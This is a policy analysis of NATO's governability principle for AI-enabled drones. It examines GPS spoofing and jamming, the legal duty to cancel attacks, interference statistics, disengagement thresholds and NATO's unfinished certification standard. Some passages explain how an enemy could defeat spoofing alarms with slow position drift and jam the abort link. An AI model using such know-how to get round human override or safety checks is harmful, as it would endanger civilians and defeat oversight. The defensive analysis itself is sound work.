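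A minute later, a second navigation source confirms that the drone is two kilometres from its computed position. The narrow reading still requires nothing by the engineer's standard, because the receiver is computing what it was built to compute. By the commander's standard, the drone is now demonstrating unintended behaviour, so a corrective step must be available. The wider reading requires such a step regardless of whose intention counts. One option is disengagement; another, if the operator can steer by the video, is to fly to the depot and complete the mission.

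Then the classifier picks out a farmer's lorry, and the drone begins its approach. Both readings require a way to intervene at this point. On the narrow reading, the clause may have no effect until now, and an abort button on the console is of little use if the approach takes four seconds and the video arrives two seconds late. The wider reading is more demanding because an ability to avoid a consequence has to work in the time available.

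If the enemy has also jammed the link, the operator sees none of this, and the drone follows whatever its designers and its unit arranged before take-off. An Ally that sends drones into jammed airspace with no such arrangement could still cite the button on the narrow reading, but on the wider reading it would struggle to show that it had allowed for unintended consequences to be avoided.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

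The lawfulness principle supplies a duty that the governability clause lacks, though it is not a new one. It commits Allies to follow national and international law "as applicable", and that includes a rule on attacks that go wrong after someone has ordered them. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it "becomes apparent" that any of the following is true:

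- The objective is not a military one.
- The objective has special protection, as a hospital does.
- The expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

This is a duty to act, and it does not depend on a malfunction. An operator who sees the drone diving at a school bus must stop it if she can, whether the cause is spoofing, a bad map or her own mistake.

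Thirty of the 32 Allies are parties to the protocol. The United States signed it in 1977 but has not ratified it, and Türkiye has not signed. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, still applies to both. The International Committee of the Red Cross's study of that law includes a similar rule that the parties to a conflict must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. The United States has criticised the study's methods but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. An American operator who watched the drone dive at the bus would probably have to stop it too, though the legal argument would be less direct.

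In ordinary usage, "apparent" means that something has become clear to someone. Suspicion alone does not meet that standard, and a missing road has several innocent explanations. If every doubt triggered the rule, few attacks could go ahead in a war full of electronic interference. Doubt still has legal consequences under other parts of Article 57. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and forces must take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations. An operator who suspects spoofing should therefore check before she lets the drone strike. If she has no means of checking, the case for holding fire is much stronger.

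Once spoofing is confirmed, what the operator must do depends on how the drone finds its target. If it strikes fixed coordinates, a false position means that it will miss the target her headquarters verified. She has to cancel the attack unless she has reason to think that the new point of impact is also a lawful target. The case is harder to judge if the drone recognises vehicles by their appearance. It may have found a real military lorry parked in the village, and that lorry may be a lawful target. But nobody has assessed the risk to the people living around it, so the operator would have to suspend the attack at least until someone had.

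The rule also has limits that matter for governability. It covers only attacks, so it does not apply to a spoofed reconnaissance drone that photographs the wrong area. It mainly protects civilians and specially protected people and objects, and does little for friendly troops when the false position is on the army's own side of the front. It also requires someone who can intervene. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it stated its understanding that the duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. Once a jammer has cut the link, the operator can no longer do either. Legal responsibility then rests mainly on the people who planned the attack, and on whether they took feasible precautions before launch, such as a time limit or an automatic lock on the weapon.

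### Override and its critics

Some writers close to NATO read more human authority into governability than the clause contains. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, summarises it as the principle that "maintains control over AI systems". Control is much more than an ability to take steps. He describes armed drones that work independently while operators stand ready to override them, and concludes that machines should not make final decisions on lethal effects.

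Scherrenburg also describes command systems that act automatically when every subsystem shows a green signal, and warns that they may go wrong in unforeseen circumstances. The spoofed drone fits this description closely, because a dashboard would show green throughout. In a passage mainly about future superintelligent systems, he names jamming, hacking and data poisoning as threats, and lists "safe-fail protocols" among the remedies. He does not say what a safe failure would be for a drone over the wrong village, or argue that governability creates a duty to disengage when spoofing is suspected.

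Boardman and McNeish have less confidence in human override. They cite jamming, but also the possibility that events move too fast for a human supervisor, that one person has too many systems to watch, or that the information is too complex to follow. They also discuss "nominal human control", in which someone sits at the console largely to satisfy a policy and takes the blame for a machine they could not really influence. Supervision comes close to this when an enemy can block the abort command.

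They build on a working description from a NATO research group, under which people must be able to make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. An earlier NATO team had divided human control into six dimensions, all of them matters of degree:

- freedom to choose among courses of action
- the ability to change the system's behaviour, in real time or in advance
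- enough time to intervene
- an adequate understanding of the situation
- an adequate understanding of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do

The list is a better guide to the drone than the clause. Spoofing mostly damages the operator's understanding of the situation, while jamming removes her ability to change the drone's behaviour in real time. An Ally that provides an override gives her that ability as long as the link holds, but does nothing to protect her understanding of the situation.

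The Defense Innovation Board had similar disagreements. Federal News Network quotes its chairman, Eric Schmidt, as saying there was a line that should not be crossed because doing so would violate the notion of "a human in the loop". Yet the Board conceded in its own recommendations that humans could not always be in the loop. The two positions are compatible if control includes limits that people set in advance, but then "in the loop" no longer means that a person approves each action.

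More recent work has not ended the argument, although few of the participants doubt that human control matters. Bryson (2026) wrote *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary* partly to persuade the United States, the European Union and other NATO members and partners that they can maintain that control. A January 2026 report from NATO's Science and Technology Organization noted broad consensus that "meaningful human control" is necessary on future battlefields, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. But Boardman and McNeish observe that states have not agreed on a definition of human control over autonomous weapons or any other military AI. They also cite the objection that "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous to be useful in policy or law, which could also be raised against "appropriate human-machine interaction".

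### What the clause requires, permits and leaves to Allies

The published clause requires an Ally's drones to allow some human interaction, to have some means of detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and to allow some corrective step when they behave in unintended ways. A strike drone that searches for targets for an hour after launch, with no automatic limit and nobody able to redirect it, would be hard to reconcile with the clause.

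The clause permits almost any response to suspected spoofing. An Ally may programme its drones to disengage as soon as their sensors disagree, or leave the decision to the operator. It may continue a mission after confirmed spoofing if the crew has another way to find the target. The law on attacks rules out some of these choices, mainly when an error is clear and someone can still prevent the strike.

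Allies have to decide for themselves how certain of spoofing the operator must be, how long she may spend checking, whether the drone may decide for itself when the link is down, and which fallback state it then enters. National rules, such as the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, or the unpublished part of NATO's strategy may cover some of these points. Otherwise, two Allies could fly the same model of drone over the same sector and both comply with the clause, even if one drone turned back at the first mismatch and the other continued until a terrain camera confirmed the error. A joint commander who wanted both drones to behave the same way would have to write the rule into the orders for the operation.

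## Electronic warfare since 2022 and the cost of disengaging

The governability clause lets an Ally's drones turn back at the first sign of spoofing, but if they did so near a Russian transmitter, few might reach their targets. Interference with satellite navigation has become routine around the Baltic. In Ukraine, electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to jam or deceive an opponent's equipment, reportedly stopped almost half of Russia's long-range attack drones and decoys in late 2024. Whether a drone should disengage depends on how likely the suspected spoofing is to be real, and on how much harm would result from turning back or continuing by mistake.

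### Interference around the Baltic

Sweden's transport agency recorded 55 cases of interference with satellite navigation in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 733 in 2025 up to 28 August. LB.ua's *Швеція фіксує різке зростання GPS-перешкод від Росії над Балтійським морем* (2025), a Ukrainian report that relays The Guardian, adds that the agency located the sources on Russian territory. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* reports that governments in the region, which pooled their figures for the International Civil Aviation Organization, counted nearly 123,000 affected flights in the first four months of 2025, with an average of 27.4 per cent of flights affected in April.

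*Fusion on paper or in practice* (Zuber and Herr, 2026) reports that jamming affected 85 per cent of flights into and out of Estonia, and that Poland recorded 2,732 cases in January 2025, up from 1,908 in October 2024. The Polish figures count each affected aircraft once a month, however many of its flights lost signal.

These numbers are hard to compare, even for a single event. On the evening of 9 November 2026, interference disrupted satellite navigation over the Netherlands for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) gives one tracking service's count of around 50 aircraft. UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* gives another analyst's higher count, which seems to include parts of neighbouring countries. Only seven crews bound for Schiphol reported a problem to air traffic control.

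The figures also do not show how often anyone spoofs an aircraft. In *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*, from Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, the engineer Ivo Müürsepp complains that people often use one general term for jamming and spoofing. An Estonian air traffic controller explains in ERR's *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions* that the interfering signals travel in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth shields Tallinn Airport while airliners high above the country lose their GPS signal. In central Estonia, a low-flying drone might therefore meet less interference than an airliner. Near the eastern border, a drone can meet a great deal of interference, and the Estonian police have closed a five-kilometre strip there to drones to prevent accidents.

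Military figures are scarcer because many governments treat them as sensitive. Several German warships briefly lost satellite navigation during an exercise in the Gulf of Gdańsk in April 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku*, a Polish report on an investigation by The Times.

Civil aircraft have mostly kept flying despite GPS interference. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that broke off its approach to Kuopio, climbed, changed runway and direction, and still landed on time. All seven flights to Schiphol also landed safely. But in 2024 Finnair suspended its route to Tartu, Estonia, for a month after two of its aircraft failed to land there. At the time, approaches to Tartu depended on satellite navigation. If every flight had turned back at the first sign of interference,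 more than a quarter of the region's flights in April 2025 would have failed to arrive.

### Drones lost in Ukraine

The clearest published figure for drones lost to electronic warfare is from late 2024. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* relays an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, of Russian Shahed-type attack drones and decoys in October and November of that year. The figure relies on wartime reports and combines armed drones with decoys. "Lost" means only that a drone did not reach its intended target, so some may have crashed and others may have flown on for hours.

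Later figures tend to combine all causes of drone loss. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, that about one in ten of Ukraine's long-range drones hits its target when Russian air defences are saturated or broken through. The estimate does not separate drones that Russia shot down from those it jammed or spoofed.

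Interference also affects which missions armies can attempt. According to ISW's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction*, dense air defences and electronic warfare kept both sides from using aircraft or drones against supply routes behind the front for about three years, until Russia adapted its drones in 2025. In January 2026 Russian developers began fitting large numbers of drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which extended their range. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February. ISW judged in *Russia's quest to intensify the theater-wide battlefield air interdiction campaign* that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian logistics. Losing the satellite link was enough to reduce Russia's capability, without any spoofing.

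Ukraine has looked for ways to keep its drones attacking despite interference. CFR's *How Ukraine's drone innovation reversed Russia's momentum* describes one-way attack drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and a growing reliance on AI when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Zuber and Herr quote CSIS research that found autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate against targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Those figures do not separate jamming from other causes of a miss.

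A cable supports governability because the operator keeps control without a radio link that can be jammed. Autonomous navigation can reduce governability because it lets the drone continue without a link, and the operator may then have no way to stop it.

Lessons from the war may also date quickly. A London School of Economics paper (LSE, 2026) estimates that uncrewed systems produced today will be vulnerable to new electronic warfare within six months. Ukraine is also fighting for its survival, so it may accept risks that an Ally flying near its own towns would refuse. Similarly, Zuber and Herr consider Ukraine's choice to put speed before security in its military cloud systems rational for a country under existential threat, but they advise NATO not to copy it wholesale.

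### NATO's Autonomy Implementation Plan

In October 2022, eight months into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, NATO adopted its Autonomy Implementation Plan, which extends the six principles to autonomous systems that rely on AI. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, NATO defines an autonomous system as one that pursues goals within defined parameters by "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". This unpredictability makes spoofing harder to notice. If a drone turns unexpectedly, the operator cannot easily tell whether it has found a better route or is following false position signals from an enemy.

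In the published summary of the plan, NATO says that it and the Allies need to protect against "interference and deception in our systems". This most naturally includes jamming and spoofing, though the summary names neither and does not mention loss of link. The passage comes under the heading "Protecting our edge", next to keeping the alliance's technology away from competitors. NATO is concerned there with preventing deception, and gives no instruction for a system that an enemy has already deceived.

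NATO also wants to build "appropriate levels of trust" in autonomous systems by establishing trust in technology, operational trust and public trust. The summary does not define these terms. A rule on disengagement could easily strengthen one kind of trust while weakening another. Crews who see their drones turn back for no good reason may stop relying on them, or switch off the detector. The public is more likely to lose trust after a spoofed drone hits a village.

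### How suspicion arises

A drone's software can check the position from its satellite receiver against a second estimate, which it calculates by taking the last position it accepted as reliable and adding the movement its motion sensors have measured since. A large gap between the two triggers an alarm. Because motion sensors accumulate error, the permitted gap has to grow during the flight. If, for example, the error can grow by 50 metres a minute, a gap of 300 metres is suspicious after two minutes but could be ordinary drift after ten. An enemy who fakes the satellite signal and shifts the false position by less than 50 metres a minute may never trigger the alarm.

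The signals themselves can also look wrong. Counterfeits from one transmitter all come from the same direction, rather than from satellites spread across the sky, and an antenna with several elements can detect this. A clumsy attacker may also cause a sudden rise in signal strength or a jump in the receiver's clock, though a careful one avoids both by matching the real signals first. Reflections from buildings or a friendly jammer nearby can also make signals look odd.

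A low confidence score, which means a classifier only weakly favours the label it chose, is often the first reason to doubt that label. A high score is weak reassurance. EDA's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), by a working group of the European Defence Agency, warns that a system may give high confidence to wrong predictions. It recommends monitoring models in service and detecting inputs that differ from the training data. It also notes that one misclassified frame in a video may do no harm. Software can compare neighbouring frames and flag a vehicle that is labelled a tank in one frame and a bus in the next. These checks on the classifier would not reveal a spoofed receiver.

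Even when an alarm is justified, operators may not be able to tell what caused it. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, found that military systems with AI are becoming so complex that foreign interference is difficult to distinguish from system failure. The Atlantic Council conducted the study in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which funded it. The finding is an expert judgment based on desk research, interviews, a closed workshop and scenarios. The study did not test any equipment.

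The distinction between a broken receiver and spoofing matters a great deal for the next sortie, though it may matter little in mid-flight, when the operator cannot trust the position either way. If the receiver was broken, a second drone will probably get through, but if an enemy is transmitting, the second drone will meet the same trouble in the same place. A unit that cannot tell the two apart also cannot learn how common spoofing is in its sector. Kunertova recommends defences that continuously check for deception and run diagnostics for malfunctions.

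Finding out who is responsible is even harder. After days of interference around Stockholm in November 2026, Swedish officials saw no sign of a natural cause such as a solar storm but would not blame a foreign state without concrete evidence, according to Європейська правда's *Естонія, Швеція та Фінляндія зіткнулися зі збоями GPS* (2026).

### How often an alarm is right

The same alarm can be weak evidence of spoofing in one sector and strong evidence in another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector catches 95 per cent of spoofing and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of clean sorties. The table shows the results over 10,000 sorties.

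| | Enemy spoofs 1% of sorties | Enemy spoofs 30% of sorties |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed sorties | 100 | 3,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 2,850 |
| False alarms | 198 | 140 |
| Total alarms | 293 | 2,990 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | about 32% | about 95% |
| Spoofed sorties without an alarm | 5 | 150 |

The detector catches 95 per cent of spoofed sorties and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of clean ones. If an enemy spoofs a share *s* of sorties, the chance that an alarm is right is 0.95*s* / (0.95*s* + 0.02(1 − *s*)). In the quiet sector, about two alarms in three are false, even though the detector is good, because only one sortie in 100 is spoofed. A crew that learned there to ignore alarms would be dangerously wrong to do so after a transfer to the heavily spoofed sector. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring in the heavily spoofed sector, since about 2 per cent of sorties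 without one are spoofed.

An army therefore needs a local estimate of how common spoofing is. The Baltic figure of 27.4 per cent is close to the higher rate in the example, but it includes jamming and comes from airliners, so it would be a poor estimate for a drone flying at 200 metres.

### When disengaging is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an enemy is spoofing the drone, given the information available to the operator or the software. *F* is the cost of disengaging when the signals are genuine. *M* is the extra cost of carrying on, rather than disengaging, when the drone is being spoofed.

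If the drone disengages, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it carries on, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Disengaging is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For a strike drone near a village, a wasted sortie might count as a loss of 1, and carrying on while spoofed and hitting the village as a loss of 10. Disengaging would still have wasted the sortie, so *M* is 10 − 1 = 9, and the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. An alarm in the quiet sector has a 32 per cent chance of being right, which is above the threshold, so it justifies turning back.

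If a drone is spoofed over empty ground with no friendly troops nearby, little more than the drone and its warhead may be lost. If *M* is only 1 in that case, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The drone should then continue after an alarm in the quiet sector but turn back after an alarm in the heavily spoofed sector.

For a missile-defence battery, by contrast, disengaging needlessly can be the worse error. The battery's radar tracks incoming missiles and its software helps to assign interceptors to them, so an enemy might try to deceive it with false radar echoes. If it carries on while deceived, it may waste interceptors on missiles that do not exist, but if it disengages needlessly during a real attack, it leaves a city undefended. If *F* is 9 and *M* is 1, the threshold is 90 per cent, and an alarm that is right 32 per cent of the time falls far short of it.

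In a quiet week the same battery might need a very different rule. Disengaging would do little harm because nobody is attacking, but a false track could lead the crew to fire at an airliner. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 99, a suspicion of just over 1 per cent justifies holding fire. An alliance-wide rule to disengage on suspicion would work well that week but could be disastrous during the attack.

The formula's usefulness depends on the values people assign to each loss, and there is no agreed way to weigh a wasted sortie against a dead civilian. The formula also cannot override the legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack once the mistake is apparent.

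### An enemy who knows the rule

The formula assumes that the risk of spoofing does not depend on how drones respond to it, but an enemy who learns that drones turn back after an alarm has a reason to cause alarms. If he transmits false signals at all 10,000 sorties in the example, 9,500 of them will turn back, and a better detector would increase that number. A signal too crude to steer a drone to the wrong village may still trigger the alarm, and it costs far less than an interceptor missile. The enemy takes some risk, because transmitting reveals the transmitter's position.

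The same trick could be worse for the missile-defence battery. An attacker could send obviously false echoes, wait for the battery to shut itself down, and then launch real missiles.

Kunertova's study examines how adversaries might counter military AI but does not discuss triggering a system's own safeguards, though adversaries have a clear incentive to do so. Müürsepp told ERR that Russia reportedly has a large network of small jammers near the border, some on mobile-phone masts, mainly to protect strategic sites from drones. Jamming serves that purpose equally well whether a drone crashes, strays or flies home as programmed.

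Disengaging can also be unsafe if the fallback state relies on the deceived sensor, because the drone may come down in a town or cross a border. Spoofing may be one reason drones from the war have entered the airspace of Russia's neighbours. In the village example, suppose that disengaging while spoofed costs 8 instead of 1 because the drone cannot find its way home. *M* then falls from 9 to 2, and the threshold rises from 10 to about 33 per cent, so the alarm in the quiet sector, at 32 per cent, no longer justifies turning back. An Ally that wants its drones to disengage readily therefore needs to give them a safe way to do so.

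### Ways to avoid an all-or-nothing choice

A drone could lock its weapon for half a minute and keep flying while it checks its position, rather than attack or go home. If that delay wastes only 0.05 of a sortie and prevents the same harm to the village, the threshold falls to about half of one per cent, so almost any alarm would justify the delay. The Finnair crew at Kuopio did something similar when they broke off one approach and made another. A missile-defence crew could distrust only the tracks that a single radar reports and keep firing at those that a second radar confirms.

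The enemy can still exploit a graded response. If the weapon stays locked for as long as the alarm lasts, the enemy can keep it locked just by continuing to transmit. The drone needs another source of information to check whether the alarm is right.

Independent sensors can provide it, such as Kunertova's example of a camera that matches the ground below to stored satellite images. Suppose this check has the same error rates as the first detector, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. In the quiet sector, a second alarm raises the probability of spoofing from 32 to about 96 per cent, while no alarm lowers it to about 2 per cent. Either result settles the decision for the drone near the village.

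The benefit disappears if the sensors are not independent. For example, if the software uses the satellite receiver's position to choose which stored image to compare, one false signal may mislead both checks. The enemy can also attack cameras directly, and Kunertova's experts listed blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms among the most likely attacks on military AI. Kunertova expects the trend towards cheaper weapons to make shielding and hardening difficult, because protection adds cost and weight and reduces endurance.

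Handing the decision to an operator helps only if the link works and the operator can see more than a computed position on a map. Kunertova's experts considered people the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, because of phishing, manipulation, cognitive bias and the loss of skills. To address this, Kunertova wants training exercises to include ambiguous data, degraded sensors and manipulated inputs, so that troops learn to question AI outputs without slowing down.

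Commanders can also reduce the harm that a deceived drone can do. Sending it over ground with few civilians makes *M* smaller, so the drone can continue despite stronger signs of deception before it has to turn back. A time limit on the weapon helps even when the drone's position reading is false. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour in still air, with its weapon unlocked for five minutes, can travel only about eight kilometres in that time. These limits reduce flexibility, because a drone with a five-minute window may arrive just after the lorries have left.

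Some military planners want the opposite default, with aircraft carrying on when communications fail. *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms*, a July 2026 white paper from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) in Germany, covers aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones and can carry out tactical tasks without continuous operator control. It recommends that they keep functioning when command and control is "degraded, disrupted, or denied". The paper is not NATO policy, and its stated purpose is to inform later work, not to direct it.

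The centre also recommends meaningful human control appropriate to the mission when these aircraft use lethal force, and rules of engagement for autonomous action in contested environments. It does not mention spoofing or disengagement. An aircraft that keeps going after losing its link is more useful when jamming is widespread. But if an enemy has also spoofed its position, its operators may be unable to call it back.

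Many of these aircraft would be "attritable", meaning commanders can accept losing them on dangerous missions. A wasted sortie then matters less, but so does losing the aircraft, so harm to people on the ground becomes a larger part of the decision. In one of the centre's scenarios, they help break through Russian air defences around Kaliningrad, which Estonian officials name as one of the two main sources of satellite-navigation interference in the Baltic region. Turning back at the first suspicion of spoofing might keep the aircraft from ever getting close enough to be useful there, but they could strike the wrong place in a populated area if they ignored every alarm.

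## The Review Board and its certification standard, from 2022

Whether a drone should turn back after an alarm depends on how good the alarm is and how safe the fallback state is, so somebody has to check both before the drone is sent to the front. In October 2022 NATO set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help turn the six principles into practical checks, starting with a certification standard that it hoped to finish by the end of 2023. No finished standard appears to be public. Based on what NATO has disclosed of the plan, certification would mainly show how a team had worked, and might not show whether its drone withstands deception.

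### The Board's mandate

When defence ministers agreed to establish the Board on 13 October 2022, NATO announced that the Board would "govern" the responsible development and use of AI and data across the NATO Enterprise. That word suggests more power than NATO describes in the founding summary. The summary presents the Board as a forum and a "focal point" that guides, supports and shares information, and mentions no power to reject an assessment or stop a project.

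Each Ally nominates one member to the Board. Members may come from government, academia, the private sector or civil society, and may work in any field from computer science to philosophy. Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for developing NATO's forces, chairs the Board jointly with the assistant secretary general for innovation, hybrid and cyber, according to the command's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

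The founding summary gives the Board three tasks:

- Produce toolkits for the NATO Enterprise, including the certification standard. Allies may use them if they wish.
- Guide the Enterprise. The people who run its AI and data projects "periodically" assess their own work against the six principles, and the Enterprise must comply with the standard "once issued".
- Support Allies by sharing what it learns, which they can apply at home on a voluntary basis.

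The summary does not specify how often "periodically" is, who reads the assessments, what happens after a bad one, or who would issue a certificate. It also warns that the Board's work must not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. A month of trials that reveals how a drone could be led to the wrong village is clearly necessary, but a project manager with a deadline may disagree, and the summary does not specify who decides which barriers are necessary.

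The scheme is compulsory for NATO's own AI systems but not for those of Allies, who own the armed drones. In 2022 NATO was piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis. Allied Command Transformation's article describes AI FELIX, which labels incoming documents and sends them to the right staff, and AIDA, which answers questions from files on NATO's classified network. A mistake by either is unlikely to kill anyone directly.

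An enemy can still reach some of the Enterprise's own systems. The command is also working on software that tracks opinion and narratives in public media, and on a decision aid that reads open sources continuously. An enemy might only need to publish enough false material to mislead either system. A self-assessment of such a system would have to treat manipulation as seriously as a self-assessment of a drone would.

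The arrangement also puts Allied Command Transformation in an awkward position, because it develops several of these systems and helps chair the body that oversees them. The command says that all its AI applications for wargames follow the principles. This may well be true, but the command cites no assessment, so outsiders cannot check.

### What happened to the standard

The Board first met on 7 February 2023. NATO (2023) announced that the standard was due by the end of the year and would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. Traceability gives reviewers the records they need to reconstruct what a team did. In the 2021 strategy, NATO included verification, assessment and validation mechanisms under that principle.

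"Checks and balances" usually means that one body restrains another, which is hard to reconcile with self-assessment by projects. The standard also had a wider audience in the announcement than in the founding summary. It was to help "industries and institutions across the Alliance", so a drone manufacturer might have followed it even without a request from its government.

On 28 November 2023, David van Weel told reporters that NATO still expected to complete the standard by the end of the year, according to C4ISRNET. The public record contains several later mentions of the Board but no announcement that it had finished the standard.

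Nguyen's slides from NATO headquarters, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (May 2024), still described the Board's job as translating the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits. Her list of milestones included the Board's creation but no completed standard, though this proves little because most entries are strategies and plans. NATO's summary of its revised strategy that July mentioned neither the Board nor its standard, but anticipated "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools. In October 2025, a reading list from NATO's library, NATO LibGuides, listed the start of work on the standard but not its completion.

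The best evidence is the timeline of innovation milestones that NATO updated in July 2026. It lists the Board's first meeting but nothing later about the standard, even though it includes much smaller events, such as the opening of a regional office in London and the launch of a pilot product catalogue. On the same page, NATO still describes the Board as the focal point of its work on responsible AI, so it has evidently not disbanded the Board.

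The Board does not appear to have published a standard, toolkit or assessment template. It may have finished the standard and circulated it internally. The phrase "a growing range" may mean that some tools existed by mid-2024, although it appears in a list of desired outcomes. Alternatively, drafting may have stalled. At the November 2023 briefing, van Weel said that NATO would revise its AI strategy in 2024 to cover generative AI, so it would have been an awkward time to settle a standard based on the old strategy. NATO has not publicly confirmed either explanation.

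Kunertova recommends that NATO keep enemies uncertain about its sensitive AI systems to help deter them, as long as this does not weaken accountability inside the alliance. That is a good reason to withhold test results and the thresholds at which a drone fails, but a much weaker reason to withhold a process standard, which need not contain either. The Pentagon, for instance, publicly advertises a self-evaluation toolkit for its own AI projects on Tradewind AI.

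### The drone in a self-assessment

A process standard prescribes the steps a developer must follow, not the performance a product must reach. Suppose an Ally volunteers to use the Board's tools for its strike drone. NATO has not published the questions, so those below are guesses based on the wording of the principles. The test results are invented.

| Question | The team's honest answer | What an enemy could still do |
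|---|---|---|
| What is the use case? | Finding military lorries in open country, by day, despite interference with satellite navigation | Interfere in a way the team did not have in mind |
| Has the team analysed the threats? | Yes. Its register lists spoofing, jamming, painted patterns and poisoned training data | Use two of them at once |
| Does the spoofing alarm work? | Yes. It went off on all 40 flights in which a transmitter suddenly shifted the drone's position by two kilometres | Shift the position slowly |
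| Can the operator disengage the drone? | Yes. The button worked within a second on the test range | Jam the radio link |
| Is there a fallback state? | Yes. The drone returns to base by satellite navigation | Keep transmitting, so that the drone heads for the wrong place |

Every answer is true, and a reviewer would have no reason to fail the team. The 40 flights are also decent evidence about sudden jumps. If they fairly represent such attacks, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the alarm catches at least 93 per cent of them.

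The flights provide no evidence about slow drift. If the alarm has to tolerate 50 metres a minute of motion-sensor error, an enemy who moves the false position by 45 metres a minute could put the drone 1.8 kilometres off course after 40 minutes without triggering it. If the enemy also jams the link, the operator cannot use the off switch. The team has documented both the switch and a threat analysis, but neither helps against this combined attack.

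Reassessment might reveal the problem, but only if it happens more often than the enemy changes methods. The London School of Economics paper on the war in Ukraine estimated that uncrewed systems become vulnerable to new electronic warfare within six months. At that rate, a team that assesses its drone once a year will rely on an outdated assessment for about half the year.

Paperwork has its uses. A team that has to name a fallback state is less likely to field a system without one. Good records may also work better than a flight test against data poisoning, which can corrupt the test images as well as the training images. Investigators can start from a record of who supplied and labelled each image.

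### Process standards and performance standards

A performance standard would set a result for the drone to reach. It might require the drone to warn its operator before the position error exceeds 200 metres, on at least 95 per cent of flights, against a transmitter of a stated power. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need 59 flights in a row without a failure. If the standard covered four speeds of drift, each with the radio link working and jammed, the team would need 472 flights to test all eight combinations.

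Even 472 flights would not be conclusive, because a real opponent does not pick attacks at random. Only a red team free to change its methods can imitate such an opponent, and a pass then means that this particular team could not defeat the drone with the equipment and time it had. Fixed thresholds also tempt developers to tune a product to the test.

Civilian industry uses both kinds of standard. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation establishes, maintains and improves its management of AI. Biometric Update's *Daon certified for responsible AI management, collaborating with IATA* reports that Daon, which sells identity-checking software, gained certification after an independent audit. The company says the certificate reflects its governance, from risk assessment to performance monitoring. The certificate does not show how often a mask or a photograph held up to the camera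 fools the software. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, describes how testers should present such fakes to a biometric system and report the error rates.

Process standards can be demanding. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) gives the example of DO-178C, which the aviation industry uses to gain approval for software in commercial aircraft. The standard consists largely of objectives for the development process. For the most critical software, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements, test it in great detail, and have someone other than the author check much of the work. NATO could copy the independent checking fairly easily. Tracing the code would help less, because a classifier's behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from data rather than written by an engineer to meet a requirement. Civil aviation also handles deliberate attacks under separate security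 standards.

A process can include performance tests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) starts from the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means setting out a system's context, data flows and boundaries, so that a red team can target likely threats instead of trying attacks at random. The review proposes turning the actions in NIST's supplement on generative AI into objectives for the red team and criteria for accepting the system. The framework's users still have to write those criteria, because it provides a structure but does not set a pass mark.

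The Board's standard could work the same way. It could require a team to set the largest acceptable position error before testing begins, let outsiders attack the drone, and record every failure. This would still be a process standard, because the team would choose the limit. A team might choose a lenient limit, but the commander who received the drone could at least see what it was.

NATO's 2021 call for security audits and "stress-testing" points in this direction, since an auditor who tried several speeds of drift would soon find the gap in the alarm. NATO has not publicly linked those audits to the Board's standard. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) treats certification as the last stage of an audit and an official statement that a system meets ethical principles, safety protocols and performance benchmarks. By that definition, a self-assessment against a process standard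 is preparation for certification.

### The case for a light approach and the case against it

Speed is the reason NATO itself emphasises. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* observes that certification is usually "complex, costly and time consuming", and a small drone company might not survive a requirement for 472 test flights. While soldiers wait for a certified drone, they also have to keep using the old one, which may be just as easy to deceive.

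National sovereignty limited the Board's possible role from the start. Governments that certify their own weapons were unlikely to let a committee of other countries' nominees reject those weapons. They would also have hesitated to give detailed results showing how to defeat their drones to a committee that may include company or university employees. A voluntary toolkit avoids both problems.

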